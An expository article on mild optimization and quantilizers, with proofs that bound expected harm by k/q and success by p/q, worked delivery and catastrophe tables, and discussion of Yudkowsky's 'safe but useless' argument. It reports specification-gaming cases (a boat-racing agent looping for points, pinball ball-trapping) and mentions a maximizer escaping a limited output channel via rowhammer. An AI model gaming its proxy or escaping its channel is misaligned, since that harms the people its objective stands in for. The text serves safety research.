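# Mild optimization: what has been proved about the trade-off between safety and capability

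## Mild optimization and the objection that safe systems are too weak

Mild optimization, which some researchers call soft optimization, is an approach to building AI systems that settle for an action that does well enough by their stated objective instead of searching for the best one. Most of the developed designs keep the system close to what trusted people would do, and researchers have proved limits on the harm that several of these designs can cause. The limits loosen as designers let the system outperform those people. Critics of limited AI had a similar but informal worry that a system weak enough to be safe is too weak to be worth building.

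### What goes wrong when a system maximizes

In 1984 the pizza chain Domino's began promising customers a free pizza if delivery took longer than half an hour. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon's promise of 30-minute delivery collides with memories of Domino's drivers crashing* that the promise won the company market share, but drivers raced to meet the deadline, and Domino's dropped the guarantee in December 1993 after a string of crashes and lawsuits. A jury had just awarded $750,000 in actual damages and $78 million in punitive damages to a woman hurt in a 1989 accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Award Ends Domino's 30-Minute Delivery Pledge* (1993). The company's president admitted that the award had tipped the decision, though he also called Domino's the safest delivery company in the world. It is hard to say how many of the crashes the deadline caused, but it clearly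 gave drivers a reason to speed.

Domino's used delivery time as a *proxy*, a stated objective for scoring actions that leaves out some of what people care about. The *true value* is what people actually wanted, which was hot pizza and no injuries. A crash is a *hidden cost*, meaning harm caused by an action but not counted in the proxy. The usual assumption is that hidden cost is zero or more, so the proxy can overrate an action but never underrate it. In the simplest models, the true value of an action is its proxy score minus its hidden cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, similarly splits true value into an explicit reward plus an implicit reward that the system has no access to.

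A driver who races still wants to get home alive, but a machine with only the delivery time as its objective has no such reason for caution, and it may be much better than a driver at finding ways to save a minute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Taylor et al. (2016) quote in a research agenda on AI alignment, said that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of them. Carey collects small examples from machine learning. A program playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners learned to circle forever through one spot that gave it points instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew long legs and fell over.

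*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes cases where a proxy agrees with the true value across the ordinary range of actions and diverges from it only at the extremes. A weak optimizer never leaves the ordinary range, so testing one may not reveal the divergence.

A smaller goal doesn't remove the pressure to optimize either. Taylor et al. imagine a system told to make just 1,000 paperclips, which then spends all its resources on making sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults. They write that people want some way to have the system "not try so hard". In 2016 they added that many AI systems already optimized mildly because they lacked the resources to do anything else, and that nobody could rely on this as the systems improved.

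### Staying close to trusted behaviour

The designs that come with theorems start from a *base distribution*, which gives each possible action a probability based on a source that people trust, such as how often a human would take that action. (When it covers a whole sequence of decisions, it is called a *base policy*.) For Domino's, it would be how its drivers drove before the company made its delivery promise. A base distribution can include harmful actions. Deliveries caused deaths at other firms too, as when a driver for an independent pizzeria in Orange County struck and killed two nine-year-olds in the autumn of 1993. But the average harm under a base distribution is low. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be sound even if nobody has inspected the apples, but a picker who optimizes as hard as possible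 might end up with the rotten one.

The *density ratio* measures how far a new system has moved from the base distribution on a given action. It is π(a)/γ(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a under the new system and γ(a) is its probability under the base distribution. In an invented example, if drivers run a red light on one trip in 1,000 without the guarantee and on one trip in 100 with it, the density ratio for running a red light is 10. An action that the new system takes less often than people do has a ratio below 1. If people would never take the action, γ(a) is zero and there is no finite ratio.

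Four designs recur in the literature:

- A *satisficer* accepts any action whose proxy score reaches a set threshold.
- A *quantilizer* picks at random, in proportion to the base distribution, from the top fraction q of actions as the proxy ranks them.
- *Best-of-n* sampling draws n actions from the base distribution and uses the one with the highest proxy score.
- A *divergence penalty* lowers the system's score as it moves away from the base distribution, usually by the KL divergence, which is an average of the logarithm of the density ratio.

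Satisficing is the oldest of these ideas. Taylor et al. trace it to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956 and credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with suggesting it for advanced AI. A satisficer has a base distribution only if its designer adds one, and this greatly affects what can be proved about it.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A maximizer told to cut cancer rates might do so by giving people some other fatal illness. If that plan is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will seldom choose it, however well it scores. But brilliant and unconventional cures may be just as unlikely, and the announcement acknowledges that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces "both the benefits and the risks"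 of AI that is smarter than people.

### The safety-capability dilemma

That concession is a weaker version of the *safety-capability dilemma*, the objection that an AI limited enough to be safe is too limited to do what people wanted it for. Critics can raise this objection against almost any plan to make AI safe by limiting it.

*Safe but useless* (Yudkowsky, 2016) sets out the objection that safe systems are too weak in general terms, as an accusation against a proposed safety measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compares such measures to safety scissors. Scissors just sharp enough to cut paper can still hurt someone who tries hard enough. Scissors with blades wrapped in foam rubber can't cut paper. Perhaps they can still cut clay, but then the inventor has to explain what very useful thing people can do by cutting clay. His AI example is a superintelligent system in a box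 that can send out only one bit, to report that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory, while a separate program verifies the proof. He thinks this arrangement is probably safe, but that nobody knows how to save the world with it.

Saving the world is a high standard for usefulness, and Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, explains why he holds to it. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's or broader. A developer who builds a deliberately weak AGI has not removed the danger, he argues, because others will soon be able to build a strong one. He guesses that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five more could. A sponge is very safe, but building a sponge does not stop a rival laboratory from ending the world six months later. The leader's AI must therefore carry out what he calls a pivotal act, a single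 very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. To give a sense of scale he suggests destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, while saying that he does not actually advocate it. An AI with the power to do that has the power to do enormous harm, so its safety cannot come from its weakness. "There are no pivotal weak acts", he concludes. (MIRI has since published an edition that speaks of pivotal "uses" and leaves the argument as it was.)

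This is the sharpest statement of the dilemma, but it is narrower than the slogan "safe but useless" suggests. An AI that cured several cancers would be useful by almost anyone's standard, yet it would fail Yudkowsky's test because rivals could go on building. The argument therefore depends heavily on the race between developers. Someone who thinks governments could hold back every developer for a long time does not need a pivotal act. Yudkowsky replies that restraint only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely everywhere. He argues that no weak pivotal act exists, partly because people have looked for one and found none, and partly because there is no reason to expect one. Both are reasonable grounds for doubt but not proof, and he says himself that nothing on his list is impossible in principle. He would also settle for imperfect safety, accepting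 an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

Whether a limited system is too weak depends on its task, and in modest applications weakness may be the goal. Programmers of chess games limit how far ahead the computer searches, as Taylor et al. mention, because players want an opponent they can sometimes beat.

### Which limited systems the theorems cover

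The dilemma also applies to many designs that don't use a base distribution. The boxed theorem-checker, for example, is limited in its output. Other proposals penalize an AI for its impact on the world, and Taylor et al. show how these penalties can also reduce the benefit: a system that must build a house with as little impact as possible may build it and then keep the owner from moving in, because a person living there affects the neighbourhood. Bounds on the density ratio apply to systems that choose actions by reweighting a base distribution, including quantilizers, best-of-n sampling, divergence penalties and some satisficers. They don't cover the theorem-checker or impact penalties.

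Researchers have proved trade-offs for other kinds of AI from quite different premises. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed. It proves that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also lets the attacker work out his, provided that the attacker is at least as good at computing as the defender and can solve systems of linear equations. In one example, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one place. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure; if both do, or neither does, each gets half. Without advice, each player expects half the treasure. If the AI could tell the defender alone where to look, she would expect three quarters, but if both players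 hear the advice, each expects half again. The trade-off arises because the AI cannot tell who is listening, and keeping its behaviour close to a human's would not help.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, work in the tradition of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They prove that for any system that is both, there are problems that a human can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. In a sense, this is also a trade-off between safety and capability, but it arises from logic and self-reference. The result neither supports nor depends on any claim about mild optimizers.

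### What a theorem adds

Taylor's result for quantilizers, as MIRI reports it, quantifies the trade-off that the informal dilemma states without numbers. A system that draws from the top tenth of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top hundredth at most 100 times. A developer who knows how much harm the base distribution does can therefore calculate how selective the system can be within a given limit on risk. Demski and Garrabrant are wary of this convenience. They describe the acceptable risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it up, while the danger also rises until the system fails, possibly without warning.

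Critics can also challenge a theorem's assumptions one at a time. Someone has to supply the base distribution and estimate its average harm, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where either would come from. Carey changes the assumption about the proxy's errors and finds that if the unstated part of the reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, a quantilizer loses its guarantee and only plain imitation of people keeps one. A quantilizer can still do well without the guarantee. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better on the true objective than systems that maximized the proxy, although the guarantee applied to only one of the tasks.

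A limit on harm shouldn't be read as a forecast either. A system whose expected harm is at most 100 times the human level may do no more harm than people do. Besides a limit on harm, the dilemma requires showing that a safe system must be weak, which means showing that staying near the base distribution limits what the system can achieve and that this limit falls short of what the job requires. Mathematics can settle the limits, but what the job requires is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about that.

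### A task with two known numbers

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose trusted people attempting a difficult task succeed 1 time in 20 and cause a catastrophe 1 time in a million. Out of a million attempts, about 50,000 succeed and about one causes a catastrophe.

The base distribution is the distribution of these people's attempts at the task. The proxy score is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, whether or not it causes a catastrophe. The hidden cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the expected hidden cost of an attempt is the probability of catastrophe, which is 0.000001 for these people.

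An AI that imitates the people perfectly matches both numbers, so it is about as safe as they are and no better at the task. A maximizer would succeed every time if it could. But if the catastrophic attempt also counts as a success under the proxy, it earns the same 1 point as a harmless success, and the maximizer may choose it every time. The density ratio for that action would then be a million, and the probability of catastrophe would be 1.

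A developer wants something in between, with a success rate well above 1 in 20 and a risk not far above 1 in a million. These rates don't determine whether the one catastrophe expected in a million human attempts would be among the 50,000 successes or the 950,000 failures. The developer is unlikely to find out by observation, because a record of 1,000 attempts has only about a one in a thousand chance of containing a catastrophe, so a useful guarantee must hold in either case.

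## The quantilizer bound on expected harm

A quantilizer's designer can guarantee a bound on its expected harm without knowing which actions are harmful. The designer only needs to know how much harm the base distribution does on average.

### How a quantilizer picks an action

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a and U(a) its proxy score. The designer chooses a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and, starting from the highest, adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. It then picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. Because q is a fraction of the probability and not of the number of actions, one very common action might fill the whole top half.

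More exactly, let M be the lowest score for which the actions scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. The quantilizer's probability π(a) is then:

- γ(a)/q if the action scores above M
- zero if it scores below M
- a share of the remaining probability if it scores exactly M.

Taylor and Carey put tied actions in an arbitrary order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities, which makes the definition a single formula. The bound on harm is the same either way.

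The LessWrong page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems a little harsh, since anyone who can sample from the base distribution can build an approximate one. For q = 0.01, one can draw 1,000 actions, score them all and pick one of the best 10 at random. A smaller q requires more sampling, because it takes 1/q draws on average to get one action from the top fraction q.

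Suppose a delivery firm scores trips by the minutes they save, and its drivers have five ways of making a trip. The q = 1 column shows the base distribution.

| Action | Proxy score | Probability at q = 1 | At q = 0.5 | At q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run red lights | 12 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Speed | 10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Carry only one order | 8 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Take back streets | 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
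| Take the main road | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected proxy score** | | **4.22** | **6.44** | **9.20** |

At q = 0.5, the top four actions have a total base probability of exactly 0.5, so each becomes twice as likely. At q = 0.1, running red lights and speeding together make up only 0.05 of the required 0.1. Each becomes ten times as likely, and carrying one order gets the other half of the probability, which makes it 3.3 times as likely.

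### Why expected harm grows at most 1/q times

The density ratio π(a)/γ(a) is at most 1/q for every action a. It is exactly 1/q for actions above the threshold and zero for actions below it. Actions at the threshold are assigned the probability that remains. The actions at or above the threshold have a total base probability of at least q, so a ratio of 1/q for all of them would make their probabilities add up to 1 or more. The ratio for actions at the threshold must therefore be 1/q or less for the total to equal 1.

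Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is zero or more, and let k be the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, Σ γ(a)c(a). Multiplying both sides of π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = k/q.

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, so the proof is complete. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the bound holds however badly the designer chose it. The proof does require nonnegative costs, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The bound covers only a single decision, and a long series of decisions can do far more harm.

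The same cap applies to building another AI. A satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if building one would be very unusual under the base distribution. If people would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. Demski and Garrabrant are less reassured, because a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. Both points are right, because the cap keeps a rare step fairly rare but gives little protection if the trusted people are engineers who build optimizers every week.

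### An adversary places the cost

The bound is also tight, so no smaller number would hold in every case. Suppose the drivers' average hidden harm is 0.2, in the same units as the proxy score, and an adversary chooses which action causes it. An action with a small base probability must do a lot of harm each time to produce that average. If running red lights, with a base probability of 0.01, causes all of it, each such trip must do 0.2/0.01 = 20 units of harm.

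| Action with all the hidden cost | Its cost | Expected cost at q = 1 | At q = 0.5 | At q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run red lights | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Speed | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Carry only one order | 1.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Take back streets | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the main road | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest expected costs at the three values of q are 0.2, 0.4 and 2, which equal k/q. The adversary achieves them by putting all the cost on an action with the largest density ratio. This works against any strategy, so a strategy's worst expected cost is always k times its largest density ratio. If q is smaller than the base probability of the top action, the quantilizer always takes that action, and the k/q bound is looser than necessary. The expected cost is zero when the harm lies in the low-scoring actions, so in that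 case a quantilizer is safer than the people it started from.

### Agents that settle on one action

A maximizer's density ratio is 1/γ(a) for the one action it takes, which is 100 for running red lights. This ratio limits the maximizer's expected harm relative to the base distribution, but it depends on how coarsely the table describes a trip. Adding details such as the exact route, speed and departure time makes any particular trip less likely, which raises the ratio. With a continuous range of actions, each one has a base probability of zero, so the adversary can assign any amount of harm to the maximizer's choice without changing the average under the base distribution.

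Adding a bonus for human-like actions doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent takes the action with the highest value of U(a) + 2 ln γ(a). In the delivery example it always carries one order, which scores 4.21, against 3.56 for speeding and 2.79 for running red lights. Its density ratio is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, so it looks quite safe. If each of the five actions is split into 1,000 equally likely versions, the bonus falls by the same amount for all of them. The agent still carries one order, but it always picks the same version, with a ratio of about 6,700, and its worst expected cost rises from 1.33 to 1,333. A quantilizer's ratio stays at 1/q because it spreads its choices over the versions.

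Leaving at one particular second is unlikely to be disastrous, but it is more plausible that one particular computer program would be, because changing one character can make a harmless program harmful. Carey found that the published methods for combining imitation with reward, as of 2019, all used some weighted sum of the two, and warns that they can incur arbitrarily severe losses when the reward is wrong. A KL penalty differs because it applies to the whole distribution of actions and so favours spreading probability across actions.

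### The most proxy score for a given guarantee

Taylor also proved that a q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any strategy whose density ratio is capped at 1/q, meaning that no action a has a probability above γ(a)/q. The q-quantilizer gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other strategy under the cap gives some probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, so moving that probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the expected proxy score.

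The worst expected cost is k times the largest density ratio, so capping one is equivalent to capping the other. No strategy that keeps expected cost within k/q for every possible cost function gets a higher proxy score than the q-quantilizer. For instance, the agent with the log-probability bonus scores 8 with a largest density ratio of 6.7, while a quantilizer with the same largest ratio (q = 0.15) scores 8.8.

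A quantilizer keeps the very top actions, where a bad proxy is most likely to go wrong. Alex Altair asked about this in a 2023 post listed on LessWrong. Suppose the delivery system excludes running red lights and draws from the next tenth of the base distribution. It speeds with probability 0.4 and carries one order with probability 0.6, so its expected score is 8.8 instead of 9.2. But speeding still has a density ratio of 10, so the adversary can assign the harm to speeding and do just as much damage. Excluding the top actions helps only if the designer has some reason to think the harm is there. Most people have such a reason with red lights, but the theorem doesn't use it.

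### A game against the adversary

Vanessa Kosoy turned this reasoning into a zero-sum game in April 2018. The agent chooses a probability distribution over actions, and the adversary chooses a nonnegative cost function C that averages at most 1 under the base distribution. The agent receives the expected value of U − ηC, where η sets the scale of the hidden cost. A natural choice for η is k, the average amount by which the proxy overrates actions under the base distribution.

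The adversary's best reply is to put the cost on an action with the largest density ratio, so the agent can guarantee its expected proxy score minus k times that ratio. Among strategies with the same largest ratio, a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score, so the agent's best strategy is a quantilizer, and k determines which one. Varying q traces the frontier between proxy score and guaranteed cost, where improving one makes the other worse. Kosoy later extended the game to sequences of decisions.

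LessWrong's *Mild optimization* describes a similar adversary in terms of outcomes, who can make an outcome terrible if it was very unlikely to begin with. An agent that steers towards one precise outcome is therefore easy for him to exploit. A quantilizer aims for a range of good outcomes and avoids narrowing the future too far, even when a narrower future would score very well.

The adversary in the game represents the designer's ignorance about where the harm lies, and need not be real. Taylor et al. describe the hidden cost as the least convenient one that is still small for the average action. This assumption is pessimistic, because real-world harm doesn't usually fall on the action that an AI has made most likely, except perhaps where the proxy itself rewards harmful shortcuts.

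### Choosing q

If true value is proxy score minus hidden cost, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. With k = 0.2, the delivery example gives:

| q | Expected proxy score | k/q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.22 | 0.2 | 4.02 |
| 0.5 | 6.44 | 0.4 | 6.04 |
| 0.2 | 8.60 | 1.0 | 7.60 |
| 0.1 | 9.20 | 2.0 | 7.20 |
| 0.05 | 10.40 | 4.0 | 6.40 |
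| 0.01 | 12.00 | 20.0 | −8.00 |

The best choice is q = 0.2. A designer can find it by starting with the top action and adding the next one as long as its proxy score is higher than the current guarantee. At q = 0.05 the guarantee is 6.40. Carrying one order scores 8, so adding it raises the guarantee to 7.60 at q = 0.2. Taking back streets scores 5, so adding it would lower the guarantee.

The best q depends heavily on k. In this example, q = 0.05 is best if k is between 0.02 and 0.12, q = 0.2 if it is between 0.12 and 0.72, and q = 0.5 if it is between 0.72 and 2.22. Above 2.22, plain imitation (q = 1) has the best guarantee. In general, imitation is best when k is at least as large as the gap between the average proxy score and the lowest one. It is also best whenever all actions score the same, since moving away from the base distribution then gains nothing. If even the best guarantee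 is worse than doing nothing, the system should do nothing. In this example, that happens once k exceeds 4.22.

At the other extreme, if k is zero, no action that people might take does hidden harm, and the system can safely pick the best of them. But with any positive k and a continuous range of actions, pushing q towards zero eventually destroys the guarantee, because the penalty k/q grows without limit and outgrows the top scores if the average score is finite.

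Demski and Garrabrant's question about how anyone would estimate the harm is therefore a serious one, and underestimating the harm is much worse than overestimating it. If k is really 0.2, the designer could get a guarantee of 7.60 by choosing q correctly. A designer who believes that k is 0.01 will choose q = 0.01 and expect a true value of at least 11, but the actual guarantee is −8. A designer who believes that k is 1 will choose q = 0.5 and get a guarantee of 6.04.

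### Targeted impact

Taylor proposed "targeted-impact" quantilization as a way to get more benefit without a proportional increase in harm. As MIRI describes it, the designer specifies a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, but doesn't require low impact overall.

If hidden harm depends on just some features of an action, the proof of the bound only needs a cap on the density ratio for those features. Suppose the delivery firm has 10,000 equally likely schedules and an AI always picks the fastest, so its density ratio for schedules is 10,000. If all the harm comes from how people drive, and they drive exactly as before, the firm gets the full benefit of maximizing over schedules while the expected harm stays at k.

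It is hard to know where the harm comes from. Domino's drivers raced after the company changed a promise to its customers, even though it hadn't changed their driving instructions. A fast schedule could easily have the same effect, and then the assumption would fail and the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

### Carey's experiments

For each of Carey's three simulated tasks, people recorded demonstrations by playing the game. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the demonstrations in the top fraction q by proxy score. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a system trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximize the proxy.

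| Task | Proxy | True objective | Demonstrations | Number in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the goal quickly | 901 | about 9 |
| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | about 38 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | about 4 |

The maximizers all gamed the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

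The quantilizers beat the maximizers, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the pinball network had only four games to learn from. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although Carey's description of the methods mentions only values from 0.125 to 0.5.

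The theorem covered only one task, Video Pinball, where trapping the ball could only reduce the true score. An exact quantilizer's expected proxy score can never fall as q gets smaller, but lowering q had no clear effect on the proxy score in this task, so the trained networks were probably poor approximations of the quantilizers in the theorem. Carey points out that the networks had only samples from the base distribution and copied the top ones imperfectly. Results were better in Hopper for a reason outside the theorem. Among the human players, leaning forward tended to go with moving well, so copying the demonstrations with the most forward lean also meant copying good ones.

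## The same ratio limits what a quantilizer can achieve

The cap on the density ratio applies to good actions as well as bad ones, so a quantilizer can make success at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI concedes that the design gives up some of the benefits of AI along with the risks, and this bound quantifies that loss.

### The limit on success

Let s(a) be the probability that action a succeeds, and let p be the base distribution's overall probability of success, Σ γ(a)s(a). The proof of the bound on harm works for any quantity that is never negative, so s(a) can take the place of the hidden cost:

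Σ π(a)s(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)s(a) = p/q.

This limit follows directly from the bound. If people succeed 1 time in 20, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 succeeds at most 1 time in 10, however good its proxy is.

Certain success requires p/q to be at least 1, so q can't be larger than p. The guaranteed limit on harm, k/q, is then at least k/p. In the example of the difficult task, people succeed 1 time in 20 and cause a catastrophe 1 time in a million:

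| q | Probability of success | Probability of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | certain | 1 in 50,000 |

At q = 0.05, the top fraction contains all the successes and nothing else. A smaller q weakens the guarantee without making success more likely, so a designer who cares only about success has no reason to choose one.

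In every row, the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe is one 50,000th of the probability of success. The people in the example also cause one catastrophe for every 50,000 successes, so even in the worst case the quantilizer causes no more catastrophes per success than they do on average.

The table assumes that the system can tell in advance which attempts will succeed. If success is partly luck, the quantilizer's success rate is lower than p/q. In the extreme case, every way of attempting the task has the same 1 in 20 chance of success, so selecting among them doesn't help, and the system succeeds 1 time in 20 at every q.

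### A comparison with repeated attempts

If trusted people made 20 independent attempts at the task, they would cause 20/1,000,000 catastrophes on average, or 1 in 50,000, which is the limit guaranteed at q = 0.05. In general, k/q is the expected harm from 1/q attempts drawn from the base distribution, so a developer who would happily let people try 20 times has little reason to object to the risk that a 0.05-quantilizer's guarantee allows.

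Best-of-n sampling shows why the two numbers should be related. A system that drafts 20 attempts and carries out only the best one can't do more harm than carrying out all 20 would. It succeeds if at least one of the 20 drafts would succeed, which has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). The 0.05-quantilizer has the same limit on harm and always succeeds.

People could also keep trying until they succeeded. That would take 20 attempts on average, so the expected harm would again be 1 in 50,000. But they would fail about 19 times first, which some tasks don't allow. For example, a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient 20 times.

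### When the guarantee is empty

Now suppose people achieve a much harder task once in a billion attempts and still cause a catastrophe once in a million. To be certain of success, a quantilizer needs a q of one in a billion, which makes the bound on the probability of catastrophe 1,000. This bound is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. In a billion attempts, people would cause about 1,000 catastrophes and succeed about once, and that success could easily be one of the catastrophes.

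The developer could settle for a lower chance of success. If t is the highest probability of catastrophe that the developer will accept, q must be at least k/t for the guarantee to meet that limit, so the probability of success is at most t × p/k. With t at 1 in 100, the system achieves the harder task at most 1 time in 100,000. Even at t = 1, where the guarantee allows any probability of catastrophe, the system succeeds at most 1 time in 1,000.

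If a quantilizer must be nearly certain to succeed, therefore, the guarantee is meaningful only if the base distribution succeeds more often than it causes catastrophe. Even then, the guarantee may be very weak. If people succeed twice as often as they cause a catastrophe, it only limits the probability of catastrophe to one half. Yudkowsky would tolerate roughly that risk for a pivotal act, but hardly anyone would tolerate it for any other purpose.

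A similar concern on LessWrong is that a quantilizer would probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable given the status quo. The p/q limit measures the shortfall, which depends on how often people succeed relative to how often they cause a catastrophe. A success rate of one in a million is good enough if people cause a catastrophe only once in a trillion attempts, but a success rate of 1 in 20 is hopeless if 1 attempt in 10 is catastrophic.

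Designers can also improve the trade-off by making the task easier. If better tools raised the human success rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 without adding risk, the guarantee for certain success would tighten from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000. For an AI that has to make one paperclip, they could provide wire and a bending machine, so that many ordinary actions would work. This helps less with a problem like curing cancer, because nobody is sure which tools to provide.

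### Bits of selection

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Getting the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits, according to *How to measure optimisation power*, which also questions what counts as a random try.

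For a quantilizer, a try is one draw from the base distribution. The quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 1 bit at q = 0.5, 4.3 bits at q = 0.05 and 29.9 bits at q = one in a billion. Each extra bit doubles both the guaranteed limit on harm and the maximum chance of success, until that chance reaches 100%.

In the two examples, people cause a catastrophe once in a million attempts, so the guarantee rules nothing out at 19.9 bits or more. The task that people achieve 1 time in 20 takes 4.3 bits, which is 15.6 below that limit. The one-in-a-billion task takes 29.9 bits, which is 10 above it.

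How much a few bits of optimization can achieve depends on the base distribution. Yudkowsky notes that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a Shakespeare play. If the base distribution were Shakespeare's own writing, one bit would be enough to get a play from the better half of his work. Yudkowsky also observes that people tend not to be impressed by obvious solutions, even ones a chimpanzee could hardly find, because their own minds produce them without noticeable effort. Similarly, when the base distribution is human behavior, whatever people do easily takes almost no bits, and the bits measure only the improvement on it.

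### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a limited output?

In 2021 a critic argued on an online forum that a quantilizer is in practice a perfect maximizer that has to describe its strategy in a limited number of bits. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so the critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure.

The argument compares a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ to a maximizer that can output about n bits, and it has two halves:

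- The quantilizer does at least as well as the maximizer. If strategies come up at random, any particular strategy that fits in n bits comes up about once in 2ⁿ draws. The best of them therefore takes up the whole top fraction, unless better strategies do.
- The maximizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A pseudo-random number generator can produce a fixed list of strategies that is as good as a random sample. About one strategy in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. The maximizer can give its position on the list in n bits plus a few more.

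This seems right as a claim about performance, and it is nearly a restatement of the p/q limit. With n bits, a system can choose among 2ⁿ drafts, so it can't reliably do a task at which far fewer than one in 2ⁿ drafts succeed.

The conclusion about safety doesn't follow, because safety depends on where the drafts come from. If a humanoid robot meant to make coffee gets random motor commands, it will almost always twitch on the floor. It will rarely make coffee or cause a disaster, and there is no particular reason why coffee should take fewer bits than a disaster. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick, and they make coffee half the time and cause a disaster once in a million attempts, coffee takes 1 bit and a disaster takes 19.9. The guarantee is useful only because the trusted distribution creates this gap, and limiting the output of a maximizer doesn't create one.

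The equivalence suggests a way to make limited output safer. Suppose people draft 16 plans and a maximizer can send only 4 bits, which name the plan to use. The chosen plan can't do more harm than all 16 combined, so the expected harm is at most 16 times the human average, even if the maximizer is hostile. Drafting new plans for each decision helps, because a fixed list, as in the critic's argument, has a small chance of containing a catastrophic plan, which a hostile maximizer would then choose every time.

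The limit of 16 covers only the harm from the plan. A powerful maximizer behind a 4-bit channel might find some other way to affect the world, such as rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory cells. A simple program that samples and scores plans is much less likely to do that. Two systems can therefore perform equally well but differ in risk, and neither the critic's argument nor the quantilizer bound covers that difference.

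### Rare successes can be worth a lot

The p/q limit applies to how often a system succeeds, not to how much a success is worth. Counting bits doesn't measure value either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains that Yudkowsky's definition uses only a preference ordering, so the best outcome gets the same number of bits whether it is slightly better than the next one or a thousand times better.

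Suppose that 1 in 1,000 successes at the difficult task is a breakthrough worth 1,000 ordinary successes, and that the proxy now ranks breakthroughs first:

| q | Probability of success | Probability of a breakthrough | Expected value, in ordinary successes | Probability of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | certain | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
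| 0.005 | certain | 1 in 100 | 11 | 1 in 5,000 |
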